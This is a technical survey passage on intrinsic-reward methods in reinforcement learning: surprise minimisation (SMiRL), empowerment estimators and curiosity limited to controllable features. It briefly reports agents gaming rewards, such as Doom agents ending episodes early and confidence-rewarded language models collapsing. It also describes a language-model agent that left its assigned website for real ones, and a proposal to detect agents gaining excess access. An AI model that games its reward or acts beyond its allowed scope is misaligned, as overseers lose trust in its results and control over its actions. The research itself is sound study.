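An agent observes nothing after it dies, so whether death is bad for an agent rewarded for familiar states depends on what the designer makes happen next. With binary features, every reward is negative or zero, so an agent gains by ending an episode early. Achiam and Sastry avoided this problem by shifting their bonuses.

The appendix to *SMiRL* reports that agents in Doom learned to end the episode as soon as possible, which took them back to a similar starting state. Berseth and colleagues therefore had to train them in "god mode", a setting in which the player cannot die. These agents learned to dodge fireballs because a hit changes what they see, not because it could kill them.

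In Tetris, an agent could keep entropy low by stacking pieces in the same tower each time and losing quickly. To prevent this, the environment clears the board after a loss but continues the episode, which always lasts 500 steps, and the record of states. Empty boards are common, so the agent is hardly penalized for what it observes right after a loss. The penalty comes from the tall stacks before the loss. They fill squares that are usually empty, and their traces in the record make the model less certain about those squares for the rest of the episode.

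In the main robot experiments, a fall could end the episode early. This can act as a hidden task reward, because a robot that stands still may be earning positive rewards that it would lose by falling. Berseth and colleagues repeated the tests with fixed-length episodes to check for this. The robot still learned to avoid falls at the cliff and on the pedestal, but learning became difficult on the moving platform. The result therefore does not depend entirely on early endings, though they evidently helped on the moving platform.

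### Predicting where the method fails

Berseth and colleagues propose a test of how unstable an environment is. They estimate the state entropy of three agents, one that plays at random, one trained with SMiRL, and one trained to seek novelty with random network distillation. The first two columns of the table show how far each trained agent's entropy is above or below the random agent's, averaged over 3 seeds. The last column adds the two. A negative sum indicates an unstable environment, where an agent can lower entropy more than it can raise it.

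| Environment | Novelty seeker | SMiRL | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doom: DefendTheLine | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom: TakeCover | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Assault | +11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Space Invaders | +1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Carnival | +20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | +5.8 | +0.3 |
| Gravitar | +30.8 | −26.5 | +4.3 |
| Berzerk | +17.2 | −2.9 | +14.3 |

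(The raw entropies in the appendix give +1.2 for the novelty seeker in TakeCover, which would make the sum −6.1.)

The first three rows are from SMiRL's own test environments, and the rest are Atari games. In DefendTheLine, random play produces about as much variety as novelty-seeking, and a skilled agent can greatly reduce it. In Berzerk, novelty-seeking produces more variety than random play, but seeking familiarity barely reduces it. On this basis, Berseth and colleagues expect SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games, though they found exceptions. In Assault, for example, the agent hides on the left of the screen but also becomes good at shooting ships.

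The test is of limited use to designers because it requires training both agents first, which makes it more useful for explaining a failure than for preventing one. It also measures what the trained agents achieved, which may fall short of what was possible. In River Raid, for example, the agent trained to reduce entropy ended up with higher entropy than random play. A large reduction in entropy does not guarantee a good score either, because an agent can also reduce entropy by avoiding the game.

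### Finding the safe room

SMiRL has a different weakness in HauntedHouse, where it did not explore enough on its own to find the one room that enemies cannot enter. The room is on the far side of a maze, behind doors whose positions change in every episode, and enemies chase the agent through the maze. Once inside the room, the agent would see very little that is new for the rest of the episode, but getting there involves more surprise than staying put.

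Berseth and colleagues then added a count bonus, an intrinsic reward for visiting locations the agent has seldom visited. With this bonus, the agent found the room and learned to search for the doors at the start of each episode. Its surprise was higher early on and much lower afterwards. The reward for familiarity can make such a search worthwhile, as in the example of the square that stays empty, but the agent cannot learn from it that a safe room exists.

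The two rewards can work together despite their apparent contradiction because they measure novelty over different periods. SMiRL compares a state only with the current episode, whereas curiosity and count bonuses compare it with everything the agent has ever experienced. After a thousand visits in earlier episodes, the count bonus for the safe room has nearly vanished. But the room is still the most orderly place in each new episode, so SMiRL continues to reward the agent for staying there. A novelty bonus also improved the robot's gait on the moving platform. It made no difference at the cliff or on the pedestal, because SMiRL alone had already found good policies there. Later methods let the agent switch between seeking and avoiding surprise instead of adding the two rewards.

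### Adding a task or an expectation

SMiRL can also supplement a task reward. Berseth and colleagues weighted it so that both rewards had a similar size. It sped up learning in Tetris and in the easier Doom scenario, where adding a curiosity bonus usually made the agent much worse. In the harder Doom scenario and a walking task, it sped up learning substantially and reduced deaths or falls. Unlike a penalty for falling, SMiRL gives the agent feedback at every step, including when it starts to lose its balance.

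For the walking task, they also tried filling the record before the episode began with states from 8 recorded walks of 256 steps each. The robot learned faster still and fell less often. In Tetris, they started the record with a picture of a board they wanted to see, such as a checkerboard, and the agent arranged its pieces to resemble it. This gives the agent the kind of built-in expectation that Friston's reply to the dark-room problem depends on. It also confirms Kiefer's observation, since the picture specifies what to build just as a reward function would.

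An independent test in a setting closer to animal behaviour was less encouraging. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) compares reinforcement-learning agents with real mice that have to avoid a predator. Mice often wait and look around before they enter a new area, and the study added a surprise penalty modelled on SMiRL to see whether an agent would do the same. The agent did not wait at the entrance, which the paper attributes to the penalty applying to surprise at every transition, whatever its source. The mice's caution depends on whether a predator might be near, and a general preference for the familiar does not capture that. However, the implementation measured surprise by forecast error, so it penalized unpredictable events more than unfamiliar states. (The printed formula has the sign that would reward surprise, although the text describes a penalty.) The result therefore counts more against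 this variant than against the original SMiRL.

### Language models rewarded for certainty

Since 2025, researchers have tried a related reward on language models. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward a model for low entropy in its predictions of the next token, or piece of a word, and note that intrinsic rewards for exploration usually do the opposite. Without seeing any correct answers, one model with 7 billion parameters improved from 11% to 27% on a set of competition problems, compared with 16% when it was rewarded only for using the right answer format. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), including SMiRL co-author Sergey Levine, use a similar measure of certainty as the only reward in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. A smaller model improved from 54% to 61% on a mathematics test, close to the 64% it reached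 when trained with correct answers. But a model can become more certain of its output without becoming more accurate. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested five such rewards and found that accuracy first rose and then fell. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewards for low entropy led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict and is perhaps a language model's closest equivalent to a dark room. When they trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, it changed between right and wrong on only 3, and on the others it became more certain of the answer it already preferred. In the extreme case, a model gives the same answer to every problem. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, studied models rewarded for agreeing with their own majority vote and traces this collapse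 to parameters that all problems share. Every problem reinforces a small shared bias towards one answer, and with more problems, each individual preference takes longer to settle, so the bias has more time to grow.

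## From 2015: learning empowerment with neural networks

Computing empowerment exactly requires listing every action sequence and knowing the probability of every outcome. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoided both requirements by training a neural network to predict, from where the agent ended up, which actions had taken it there. The more accurate the predictions, the more the actions must have influenced the outcome.

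### Guessing the actions from the outcome

Mutual information is symmetric, so it can start from the entropy of the actions $A$ instead of the entropy of the outcome $S'$:

$$I(A;S' \mid s) = H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid S', s).$$

The agent knows the first term because it chooses the actions itself. The second term is the uncertainty about the actions that remains after seeing the outcome. It depends on the true probabilities $p(A \mid S', s)$, which the agent does not know. Let $q(A \mid S', s)$ be the probabilities that the network assigns instead. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is never negative, so

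$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(A \mid S', s)}{q(A \mid S', s)}\right] \ge 0, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad H(A \mid S', s) \le -\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(A \mid S', s)\big].$$

Putting this into the first equation gives the variational bound, which Barber and Agakov had derived earlier for other purposes:

$$I(A;S' \mid s) \ge H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(A \mid S', s)\big].$$

The two sides are equal when the network's probabilities are correct. The agent can estimate the right-hand side just by acting, recording what happened and scoring the network's guesses. *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) derives the same bound for the influence of one action on a learned summary of what a camera will show several steps later.

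In the room with four reliable levers, $H(A \mid s)$ is 2 bits if the agent pulls each lever equally often. A network that always recognizes the lever from the picture gives an estimate of 2 bits. One that gives the right lever a probability of only 0.7 yields $2 + \log_2 0.7$, or about 1.5 bits, although the levers work as well as before. In the room of random pictures, the network can do no better than give each lever a probability of 1/4, and the bound is 0. An overconfident network that always gives one lever 0.97 and the others 0.01 each yields about −3 bits in that room. A low estimate can therefore mean that the agent has little control or that the network has not yet learned to recognize it.

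Empowerment also requires the best distribution over actions. For a fixed network, that distribution and the resulting estimate have a simple form. Write $u(A)$ for the average of $\log_2 q(A \mid S', s)$ after the sequence $A$. Then

$$p(A) \propto 2^{u(A)}, \qquad \hat{\mathcal{E}}(s) = \log_2 \sum_A 2^{u(A)}.$$

In the earlier example of three buttons, two of which bring up the same picture, the network can only assign a probability of 1/2 to each duplicate, so $u$ is −1 for each of them and 0 for the third button. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2, which gives the correct empowerment of 1 bit. For long sequences the sum has too many terms, so Mohamed and Rezende trained another network to output its logarithm directly. They also limited the entropy of the actions, because with continuous actions the best distribution can otherwise spread out indefinitely.

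The network predicts a sequence one action at a time, so computation grows linearly with the sequence's length rather than exponentially. It can also work from images, even though a black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 pixels has $2^{400}$ possible states, far too many to list. Mohamed and Rezende first checked their estimates in rooms with at most 400 states, where empowerment can be calculated exactly. The estimated and exact values were highest in the same places, such as the middle of an open room and beside the doors between two rooms.

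They then tried environments that change over time, still computing empowerment five steps ahead. In two rooms with a locked door between them, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and near the door afterwards. In a maze filling with lava, the agent built a wall across the entrance to a corridor and stayed behind it. In a physics simulation, it learned to keep away from a predator.

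These environments were small, and the method has been hard to extend. Ji and colleagues, whose method is described later in this section, found no public code and wrote their own version. Their version did not find the most empowered states of a pendulum or a ball in a box, and its training was unstable in larger simulations.

### Skills in place of action sequences

As *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) points out, fixing the action sequence in advance can make an agent's empowerment look much lower than it is. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) replaces the sequences with skills. The agent draws a code $z$, follows a policy that depends on the code and on everything it observes, and stops in a final state $s_f$. A network then guesses the code, and the agent receives

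$$r = \log q(z \mid s_0, s_f) - \log p(z \mid s_0),$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. On average this is the variational bound with skills in place of actions. Suppose the agent has 16 equally likely skills, but they fall into four groups of four that end in the same place. The network can narrow the code down to four, so the reward is $\log_2 \frac{1/4}{1/16} = 2$ bits. That is the logarithm of the number of skills that really differ.

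Here the agent learns $p(z \mid s_0)$ as well as $q$, so that it can drop useless skills. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) attributes the method's unstable training to learning both, since the reward is mostly noise until both estimates are accurate. Later methods keep all skills equally likely, but the same paper objects that the agent then no longer learns which skills suit which state. *The Geometry of Empowerment* proves that, for continuous codes, the agent loses nothing in principle, because a policy that takes the starting state into account can give a useful behaviour a larger share of the codes.

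*Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* shows that a version of variational intrinsic control with no limit on the number of skills has a biased reward in random environments, where it can settle on too few skills.

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, made the idea practical for simulated robots. Their method, DIAYN, fixes the probabilities of the skills and pays at every state the agent passes through, not just the last:

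$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z).$$

Eysenbach and colleagues' method also rewards varied actions within each skill. Without any task reward, simulated robots learned to walk and jump, and on several standard tasks one of the skills happened to solve the task. The researchers then used the skills as a starting point for later training and combined them for harder tasks with rare rewards.

### Rewarding outcomes that fit one skill

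DIAYN checks only whether a state gives the skill away. A robot that flails about in its own corner of the room is as easy to identify as one that walks there in a straight line, but much harder to use in a plan. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of methods that learn in several layers, gives this as the reason for DADS, the method of *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2019). DADS forecasts the next state from the skill instead of guessing the skill from the state:

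$$r = \log q(s' \mid s, z) - \log q(s' \mid s).$$

The first model predicts the outcome given the skill the agent is using, and the second predicts it without that information. The reward is the second model's surprisal minus the first's. The second model's surprisal is the usual curiosity bonus, and subtracting the first's adds a penalty on surprise. A television showing noise raises both surprisals by the same amount, so the agent gets no reward for watching it.

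The table shows average rewards, in bits, for four equally likely skills that control the picture on a screen, assuming both models are accurate.

| What the skills do | Surprisal, skill unknown | Surprisal, skill known | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All leave the same picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each brings up any of four pictures at random | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Each brings up its own picture 70% of the time, otherwise another | 2 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
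| Each brings up its own picture | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Each brings up one of two pictures of its own at random | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The last two rows tie because, with accurate models, the reward is again a mutual information, which penalizes randomness only where it blurs the difference between skills. In practice the models are imperfect and scattered outcomes are harder to fit, which probably adds to the preference for predictable behaviour. For example, the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, learned to run forwards and backwards, but DADS discouraged flips because it is hard to predict how the robot will land.

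Predictable skills make planning easier because a planner can use the model to predict where each skill would lead and then chain skills together. This approach was competitive with strong alternatives, but the reward does not encourage the agent to try everything it could do. *Predictable MDP Abstraction for Unsupervised Model-Based RL* (2023) includes DADS as a special case and adds an incentive to cover more states and actions, which improved results substantially.

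### Having options and using them

All these methods raise effective empowerment, the control that a set of skills gives the agent from its starting point. They do not send the agent to places where it could have more control. *The Geometry of Empowerment* illustrates the difference with a mountain that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent that seeks potential empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there, because it can take any trail down. An agent that has learned skills at the peak takes a different trail down for each code, and with each step it loses some of the control it had at the peak.

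The skills can still be used to estimate a state's potential empowerment. If many skills work from a state and lead to recognizably different futures, its potential empowerment must be at least as high as those skills demonstrate. In October 2026, Ji and colleagues turned this into a method with two policies, one that seeks empowered states and one that carries out skills. Training repeats the following steps.

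1. Let the seeking policy act for 100 steps, and record the state $s_0$ that it reaches.
2. Draw a random skill $z$, and let the skill policy carry it out for the rest of the episode.
3. Train a network to guess $z$ from $s_0$ and a later state.
4. Reward the skill policy for reaching states that make $z$ easy to guess.
5. Estimate the total reward the skill policy would earn from any given state, average this over eight random skills, and pay the average to the seeking policy for being in that state.

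The average in step 5 is a lower bound on potential empowerment if the networks are accurate:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[V(s;z)\big] \le I(Z;S_+ \mid s) \le \mathcal{E}(s).$$

Here $V(s;z)$ is the discounted reward from starting skill $z$ in state $s$, scaled so that the discount weights add up to 1, and $S_+$ is the state at a random later time. With a discount of 0.99, that time is about a hundred steps ahead on average.

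Step 2 starts the skills in the places where they need testing. When Ji and colleagues left out the switch and trained both policies from the usual starting state, the agent still learned skills. But the seeking policy no longer found the middle of an arena or the blocks on a table, because it had no reliable estimates for places where no skill had begun.

### What the two policies did

Ji and colleagues tested the method in three simulations: a four-legged "ant" robot in an arena with a ball, a robot gripper with three blocks (BuilderBench), and Crafter, a Minecraft-style survival game. In each, they chose which part of the state counted as the outcome.

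| Setting | What counted | Where the seeking policy went | What the skills did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | All 42 readings | Middle of the arena | Walked off in different directions |
| AntSoccer | Position of the ball | To the ball | Kicked and dribbled it in different directions |
| BuilderBench | Positions of the blocks | Behind the blocks | Knocked them in different directions |
| Crafter | The inventory | Gathered materials, built a crafting table | Mined, built and made tools |

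They compared the first three settings with their version of Mohamed and Rezende's method and with LatentGCE, which learns a simplified description of the world in which the water-filling formula for linear systems with Gaussian noise applies. In Ant, agents trained with either method hardly moved. In AntSoccer, LatentGCE agents sometimes reached the ball but then kicked it into a corner, where they could do less with it. In BuilderBench, agents trained with either method disturbed the blocks and then failed to stay near them. Both methods use action sequences fixed in advance. Neither had complete public code, so some of the gap may come from the reimplementation.

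In Crafter, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode after a billion steps. The best earlier intrinsic reward reached about 5.5 with the same training. (The step count excludes extra simulation used to train the guessing network, about 0.9 steps for every counted one.) Early in training, the agent built a "house" of plants and crafting tables to protect itself from the enemies that come at night. It also learned to dodge and kill zombies, because dying would end its control over the game. An agent that earned 1 point for each step it stayed alive learned to survive but not to do the more complicated crafting.

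### Choosing what the agent should control

The Crafter agent observed 1,345 numbers at each step but earned reward only for control over the few that describe its inventory. Ji and colleagues limited the reward this way because they did not want the agent to seek control over its own health, hunger and thirst. Full control over health includes the ability to lower it, so an agent might learn one skill for getting hurt and another for recovering.

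The choice is sensible, but it also gives the agent a lot of information about the game. The inventory holds six kinds of material and six kinds of tool. Twelve of the 22 achievements are for obtaining one of these for the first time, and four more are for placing something that uses them up. An agent that learns to vary its inventory will therefore collect achievements. The result is good evidence that the method works in a large world, but weaker evidence that a drive for control finds what matters there by itself.

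Mohamed and Rezende had hoped to avoid this choice. Their agent worked from images, so nobody had to tell it that a box was there. But the two ant settings use the same robot and ball, and the robot went to the ball only when nothing but the ball counted. When all 42 readings counted, it could produce plenty of distinguishable futures by moving its own body.

The same choice can shape the behaviour of a whole group. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah and colleagues estimated empowerment without neural networks by treating the effect of small actions as linear and the actions of other agents as noise. They simulated a flock of 125 agents that each turn towards their neighbours' heading. Such a flock soon moves in one direction, and its members lose most of their ability to choose another. When each agent also steered to maximise its control over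 its own heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In an earlier model by Charlesworth and Turner, agents kept open as many different future views of their neighbours as they could, and they formed a single aligned flock.

### High scores for trivial differences

In ablations, Ji and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time and repeatedly got agents with high empowerment estimates but little control. Their guessing network turns each state into a list of numbers $\phi(s)$ and scores a skill by how far the agent has moved in that skill's direction, $z \cdot (\phi(s_+) - \phi(s_0))$. Replacing it with a more flexible network raised the estimated empowerment in Ant but made the behaviour worse. In AntSoccer, the ball reached 280 of the arena's 576 cells during training, compared with 539 for the standard method, and the skills barely moved it.

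Similarly, in Ant the network learned to recognize skills from tiny movements when it was trained only on skills begun at the recorded state, as the definition of empowerment requires. In the continuous simulations, Ji and colleagues therefore let it learn from any pair of earlier and later states in an episode. In Crafter, the stricter version worked better because the empowerment estimate collapsed with the looser one.

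*The Geometry of Empowerment*, by several of the same researchers, proves that this is a problem with the quantity itself. In a continuous world, skills and their outcomes can have unlimited mutual information even when all the outcomes are arbitrarily close together. For example, if 1,024 skills each move a robot, without noise, to a different point on a line one millimetre long, the mutual information is 10 bits, the same as for 1,024 skills that end a metre apart. But any reward that changes smoothly with position will be almost the same across the millimetre, so choosing among the first set of skills makes almost no difference.

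*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that empowerment stays finite if differences below a chosen size are ignored. With a resolution of one centimetre, the skills on the short line carry almost no information, and the others still carry 10 bits. Ji and colleagues added random noise to the states that the guessing network saw in the continuous simulations, which has a similar effect. Either way, the designer has to decide how large a difference matters, as Jung and his colleagues did when they set the noise by hand.

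For worlds with finitely many states, the results are more favourable. *The Geometry of Empowerment* shows that potential empowerment measures how far apart the agent's possible futures lie:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \min_q \max_{p} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q).$$

Each $p$ is a distribution of future states that some policy can bring about from $s$, and $q$ is the single forecast that comes closest to covering them all. The most empowered state is central in this sense, but not necessarily in the middle of the map. In a grid world with a key that opens further areas, the agent fetched the key before it went to the middle.

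A second result gives a minimum for the average reward an agent can get on an unknown task. Suppose each state later receives a random reward, with no state favoured, and the agent then picks its best skill. If the variance of the rewards equals the number of states, the agent's average reward is at least about half the mutual information of its skills, measured in nats. This supports the old hope that empowerment prepares an agent for tasks it does not yet know. However, because the guarantee is only a minimum, it cannot rank states. A state from which the agent reliably reaches two places can have more empowerment than one from which it reaches three less reliably, and still be the worse place to wait for a task. The guarantee also does not hold if the later rewards concern only some parts of the world.

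A related reason for doubt is that the number of achievements unlocked in Crafter depends heavily on an incentive to explore that is not part of empowerment. Ji and colleagues began training with the network's raw score as the reward, which is higher the further the agent moves in the learned representation. They then gradually subtracted a correction that turns the score into an estimate of empowerment. Agents that kept the raw score throughout unlocked more than 9 achievements, while agents that used the corrected score from the start unlocked far fewer than those trained with the standard method.

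### Learning from stored data

All these estimates need an agent that tries out its skills. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, by Garg and colleagues and also from October 2026, uses recordings of past behaviour instead. Recordings don't show which skill, if any, the robot was carrying out, so there is no code for a network to predict.

They solved this by learning where each of 50 imagined skills would lead. For a skill $z$, let $d_z(x \mid s,a)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $x$ at a random time, now or later, if it starts with action $a$ in state $s$. These probabilities obey a recursion much like the one for values:

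$$d_z(x \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,[x = s] + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, d_z(x \mid s').$$

The first term counts the present state (the bracket is 1 when $x$ is $s$ and 0 otherwise), and the second adds the model's prediction from the next state. The model can be learned from single recorded steps, even if the data contain no complete run of the skill. The method adjusts the skills to make their distributions as different as possible, while a penalty keeps their actions close to the recorded ones. It also adds a little noise to the actions. Without the noise, any two paths that never meet would count as fully distinct, and the estimate would stay near its maximum of $\log_2 50$, or 5.6 bits.

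The true values are unknown in these simulations, so Garg and colleagues checked whether the estimates made sense. In recordings of the ant with a ball, the estimate rose as the ant approached the ball, dropped when the ant kicked it away, and rose again as the ant caught up. For a robot arm, the estimate fell while the arm carried a block, because the gripper had to stay closed, and rose again when the arm put the block down. Four earlier estimators, adapted to stored data, did not produce comparable maps. The one based on DADS assigned the maximum value to nearly every place.

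The strength of the penalty has to be tuned carefully. In one set of recordings, the ant nearly always dribbled when it was close to the ball. When the penalty was ten times too strong, every skill became dribbling, and the map showed low empowerment where it should have been highest.

Garg and colleagues then used the finished estimate to guide new learning on OGBench, a collection of simulated maze and robot tasks that comes with recordings. The agent had to reach goals and received no reward until it did. Rewarding the agent directly for empowerment could have kept it at the maze junction where empowerment was highest. They therefore trained a network to predict the highest empowerment reached anywhere in an episode and used this prediction as a bonus, which the agent keeps after leaving the junction. The weight of the bonus fell to zero halfway through training.

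The agent did better with the bonus than without it on five of nine combinations of task and recordings, and about as well on the other four. The bonus helped on both sets of recordings for moving a cube, two of three for the ant maze, and one of two for the teleporter maze. It did not help on either set for ant soccer, although the map for that task looked right. Garg and colleagues also combined it with random network distillation, the novelty bonus from earlier sections. The combination beat the novelty bonus alone on the cube and both mazes. They tuned the weights of both bonuses for each combination of task and recordings and reported the best results, so a designer who cannot run such a search should expect smaller gains.

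### Measuring the control of language-model agents

Effective empowerment can also serve as a measurement of an agent that someone else has trained. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, applied it to language models that browse websites and use software tools. They estimated

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[I(a; s_+ \mid s)\big],$$

the information that an action carries about later states, averaged over the states the agent visits. Their estimator turns each text into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation count as nearly the same. It then trains two scores for how well a later text fits. One uses the current text alone, and the other also uses the action. The average difference between them is the estimate. In text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the true values can be calculated, the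 rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.94.

The measure does not use the agent's goals or rewards, but it often correlated with success. When models could not reason step by step before acting, their empowerment in the grid world fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. On WebArena, a set of copies of real websites, empowerment correlated with performance in three of four areas, though Song and colleagues compared only four models. In a test of customer service with tools, empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.71 with reward. The variety of visited states had a rank correlation of −0.71, because weaker models made more varied tool calls than stronger ones.

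Song and colleagues also removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so that an agent had to find the username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and invalid ones −0.09. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the second figure reflects error in the estimate. Song and colleagues suggest using jumps in the score to detect when an agent gains more access than it should, without listing the dangerous actions beforehand.

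The measure went wrong when an agent's influence was unrelated to its task. On the copy of Reddit, one model left for real websites in 40% of its attempts, which raised its score even though it failed. In the retail part of the customer-service test, where almost every attempt failed, small models tried to use made-up tools. The error messages varied with the made-up tool, so the actions carried a lot of information about what came next.

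The formula also has a limit, because effective empowerment is zero for an agent that never varies its actions. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals in the same environments, so the agents acted differently in the same places. An agent that pursued one goal without variation would score close to zero even if it had taken over the whole site.

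## From 2017: curiosity limited to what the agent can influence

Empowerment rewards control, not surprise. A compromise is to reward surprise or novelty but compute that reward only from the parts of the world that the agent can affect. If this works, the agent gets no reward for watching a noisy television across the room but still gets one for pushing a box for the first time.

### Features that reveal the action

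Pathak and colleagues sort the changes in a scene into three kinds. The agent can control some of them. Others, such as the movements of a car that someone else drives, are outside its control but can affect it. The rest, such as leaves moving in the wind, are outside its control and do not affect it. A curious agent should ignore only this third kind.

To exclude the leaves from the features, the method trains an encoder that turns each image $s$ into a list of numbers $\phi(s)$. An inverse-dynamics model then predicts, from $\phi(s)$ and the next image's features $\phi(s')$, which action the agent took. Training does not reward the encoder for keeping information that doesn't help with this prediction. The bonus is the usual squared prediction error, measured on these features instead of on the image.

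One test in the nine-room maze replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise. An agent with the learned features still reached a perfect score from a start 270 steps from the goal. An agent that predicted raw pixels did much worse, although it had solved the same task without the noise. In a separate test without noise, with the agent starting in the farthest room, the pixel-predicting agent never succeeded, while the agent with the learned features learned the task perfectly in two thirds of its runs.

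Inverse-dynamics features help less in simple video games. Burda and colleagues found that curious agents using them outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games tested, compared with 70% for curious agents using features from a random network. The learned features had a clearer advantage in Super Mario Bros., where, unlike random features, they helped an agent trained on a daytime level explore a night-time one.

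Burda and colleagues also point out that the features may omit important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. The other driver's car is an example, because its movements don't help predict which action the agent took. Training therefore doesn't push the encoder to keep them, even though Pathak and colleagues wanted them kept.

### Never Give Up

Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, used the same kind of features to measure novelty instead of prediction error. They call the encoder's output the controllable state. The agent stores the controllable state of every observation in the current episode and earns

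$$r^{\text{episodic}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is a soft count of similar states already in the memory. A state with four close matches earns half as much as a state with one. The agent multiplies this reward by a factor between 1 and 5, which is higher for observations that are also unfamiliar from earlier episodes.

The episodic reward never fades, so it would distort the final policy. Badia and colleagues therefore trained one network to follow up to 32 policies, each with a different weight on the bonus, and measured performance using the policy whose weight was zero.

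They tested the features in mazes whose walls changed colour randomly at every step, so the agent almost never saw the same image twice. Touching a wall ended the episode. With the learned features, the agent followed each corridor as far as it could and then backtracked to the next. With random features, it learned to avoid the walls but had no reason to explore further, because stepping back and forth between two cells already produced new images.

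On Atari, Never Give Up averaged 8,400 points in Pitfall! and was the first method to score above zero there without demonstrations or hand-made features. It explored 46 rooms per episode and had to cross 14 of them before the first reward. Over all 57 games, its median score was 1,354% of the human level, below the 1,921% of R2D2, which it was built on. The coloured mazes are better evidence that the learned features help, because the Atari agent also gained from its memory and its many policies.

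### When the agent holds the remote control

The noise in both of these tests was outside the agent's control. In Burda and colleagues' maze, by contrast, the television changed channel only when the agent took a particular action, and the television drastically slowed learning even with inverse-dynamics features.

For example, suppose a screen shows one of four pictures. If the agent presses a button, the next picture is one of the four at random, and if it waits, the picture stays the same. A change of picture means the agent pressed the button, so the inverse-dynamics model has to detect changes. The encoder processes each image separately, so it has to give every picture different features. The forward model then has to predict the next picture, but it can't because the picture after a press is random. Each press therefore has 2 bits of surprisal, however often the agent has pressed before.

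The agent controls whether the picture changes but not what it changes to. Inverse-dynamics features keep both pieces of information. Counting similar states, as Never Give Up does, would help if there were only four pictures but not if the screen always showed something new, because the memory would soon contain all four.

### Choosing which object to learn to control

Blaes, Vlastelica Pogančić and colleagues, in *Control What You Can* (2019), measured control directly, by whether the agent could move a given object to a random position. Their agent sets itself one such task for each part of its environment, including its own body. It prefers tasks with a high value of

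$$|\rho_i| + \beta \cdot \text{surprise}_i,$$

where $\rho_i$ is its learning progress, here the change in its success rate at task $i$. The surprise term is 1 if the object moved in a way that the forward model clearly failed to predict, and 0 otherwise. Its weight $\beta$ is small, so it matters mainly before the agent has made any progress.

The agent also uses surprise to work out where to start. When it accidentally bumps into a tool and the tool moves unexpectedly, it records that its own position matched the tool's at that moment. After about ten such examples, it can set itself the goal of going to the tool. A planner learns the order in which tasks must be done, such as fetching the tool before moving a heavy box.

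The first test used an arena with four objects: a tool, a heavy box that moved only with the tool, an object that responded in half of the attempts, and an object that moved randomly and never responded. The agent's own movement counted as a fifth task, and the highest possible average success rate across the five tasks was 70%. After about 10 million steps, the agent could control everything that was controllable. Four other agents, two of them with curiosity bonuses, learned only to move themselves.

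Those agents had no planner and divided their time equally among the tasks, so the comparison does not show which part of the method made the difference. Removing one part at a time is more informative. Without the surprise signal, the agent also learned only to move itself. When it chose tasks at random, it still learned but took longer on the hard ones.

The second test used a simulated robot arm that needed a hook to reach a box. Blaes and colleagues' agent and a comparison agent both trained with hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the object ended up. Both solved all the tasks, but Blaes and colleagues' agent learned to handle the hook and the box faster.

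Learning progress kept the agent away from the random object, but the half-responsive one eventually took up most of its time. By then the agent had mastered the other tasks, and its success rate with this object kept fluctuating by chance. The formula uses the absolute value of $\rho_i$, so a chance drop in the success rate also counts as progress.

### Comparing an action with its alternatives

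Inverse-dynamics features can also leave out things the agent does control. If an agent steps left and pushes a box, its own change of position is enough to identify the action, so the encoder can ignore the box. Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021), in *Did I do that?*, looked for a test that would include the box.

One candidate is to ask whether another action would have had a different result. But then an agent standing idle beside a box controls the box, because it could have pushed it. Comparing each action with doing nothing fails as well, because an agent that stands still next to a bomb gets hurt. Corcoll and colleagues instead subtract the average effect of all actions. If $e^a$ is the change in the image after action $a$, the controlled effect is

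$$e_c^a = e^a - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a}\big[e^{\tilde a}\big].$$

They compare this with how people assign blame, which is by contrasting what happened with what would normally have happened. Suppose one of five actions pushes the box by one cell and the others leave it in place. The average movement across the five actions is 0.2 cells, so the controlled effect on the box is 0.8 cells for the push and −0.2 for every other action. This still attributes a small effect to an idle agent, but a threshold can remove it.

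The agent cannot try every action in the same situation, so a controlled-effects network estimates the two parts. One branch predicts the change in the image without receiving the action as input, and training pushes its prediction towards the average effect across actions. The other branch receives the action and predicts the remaining change.

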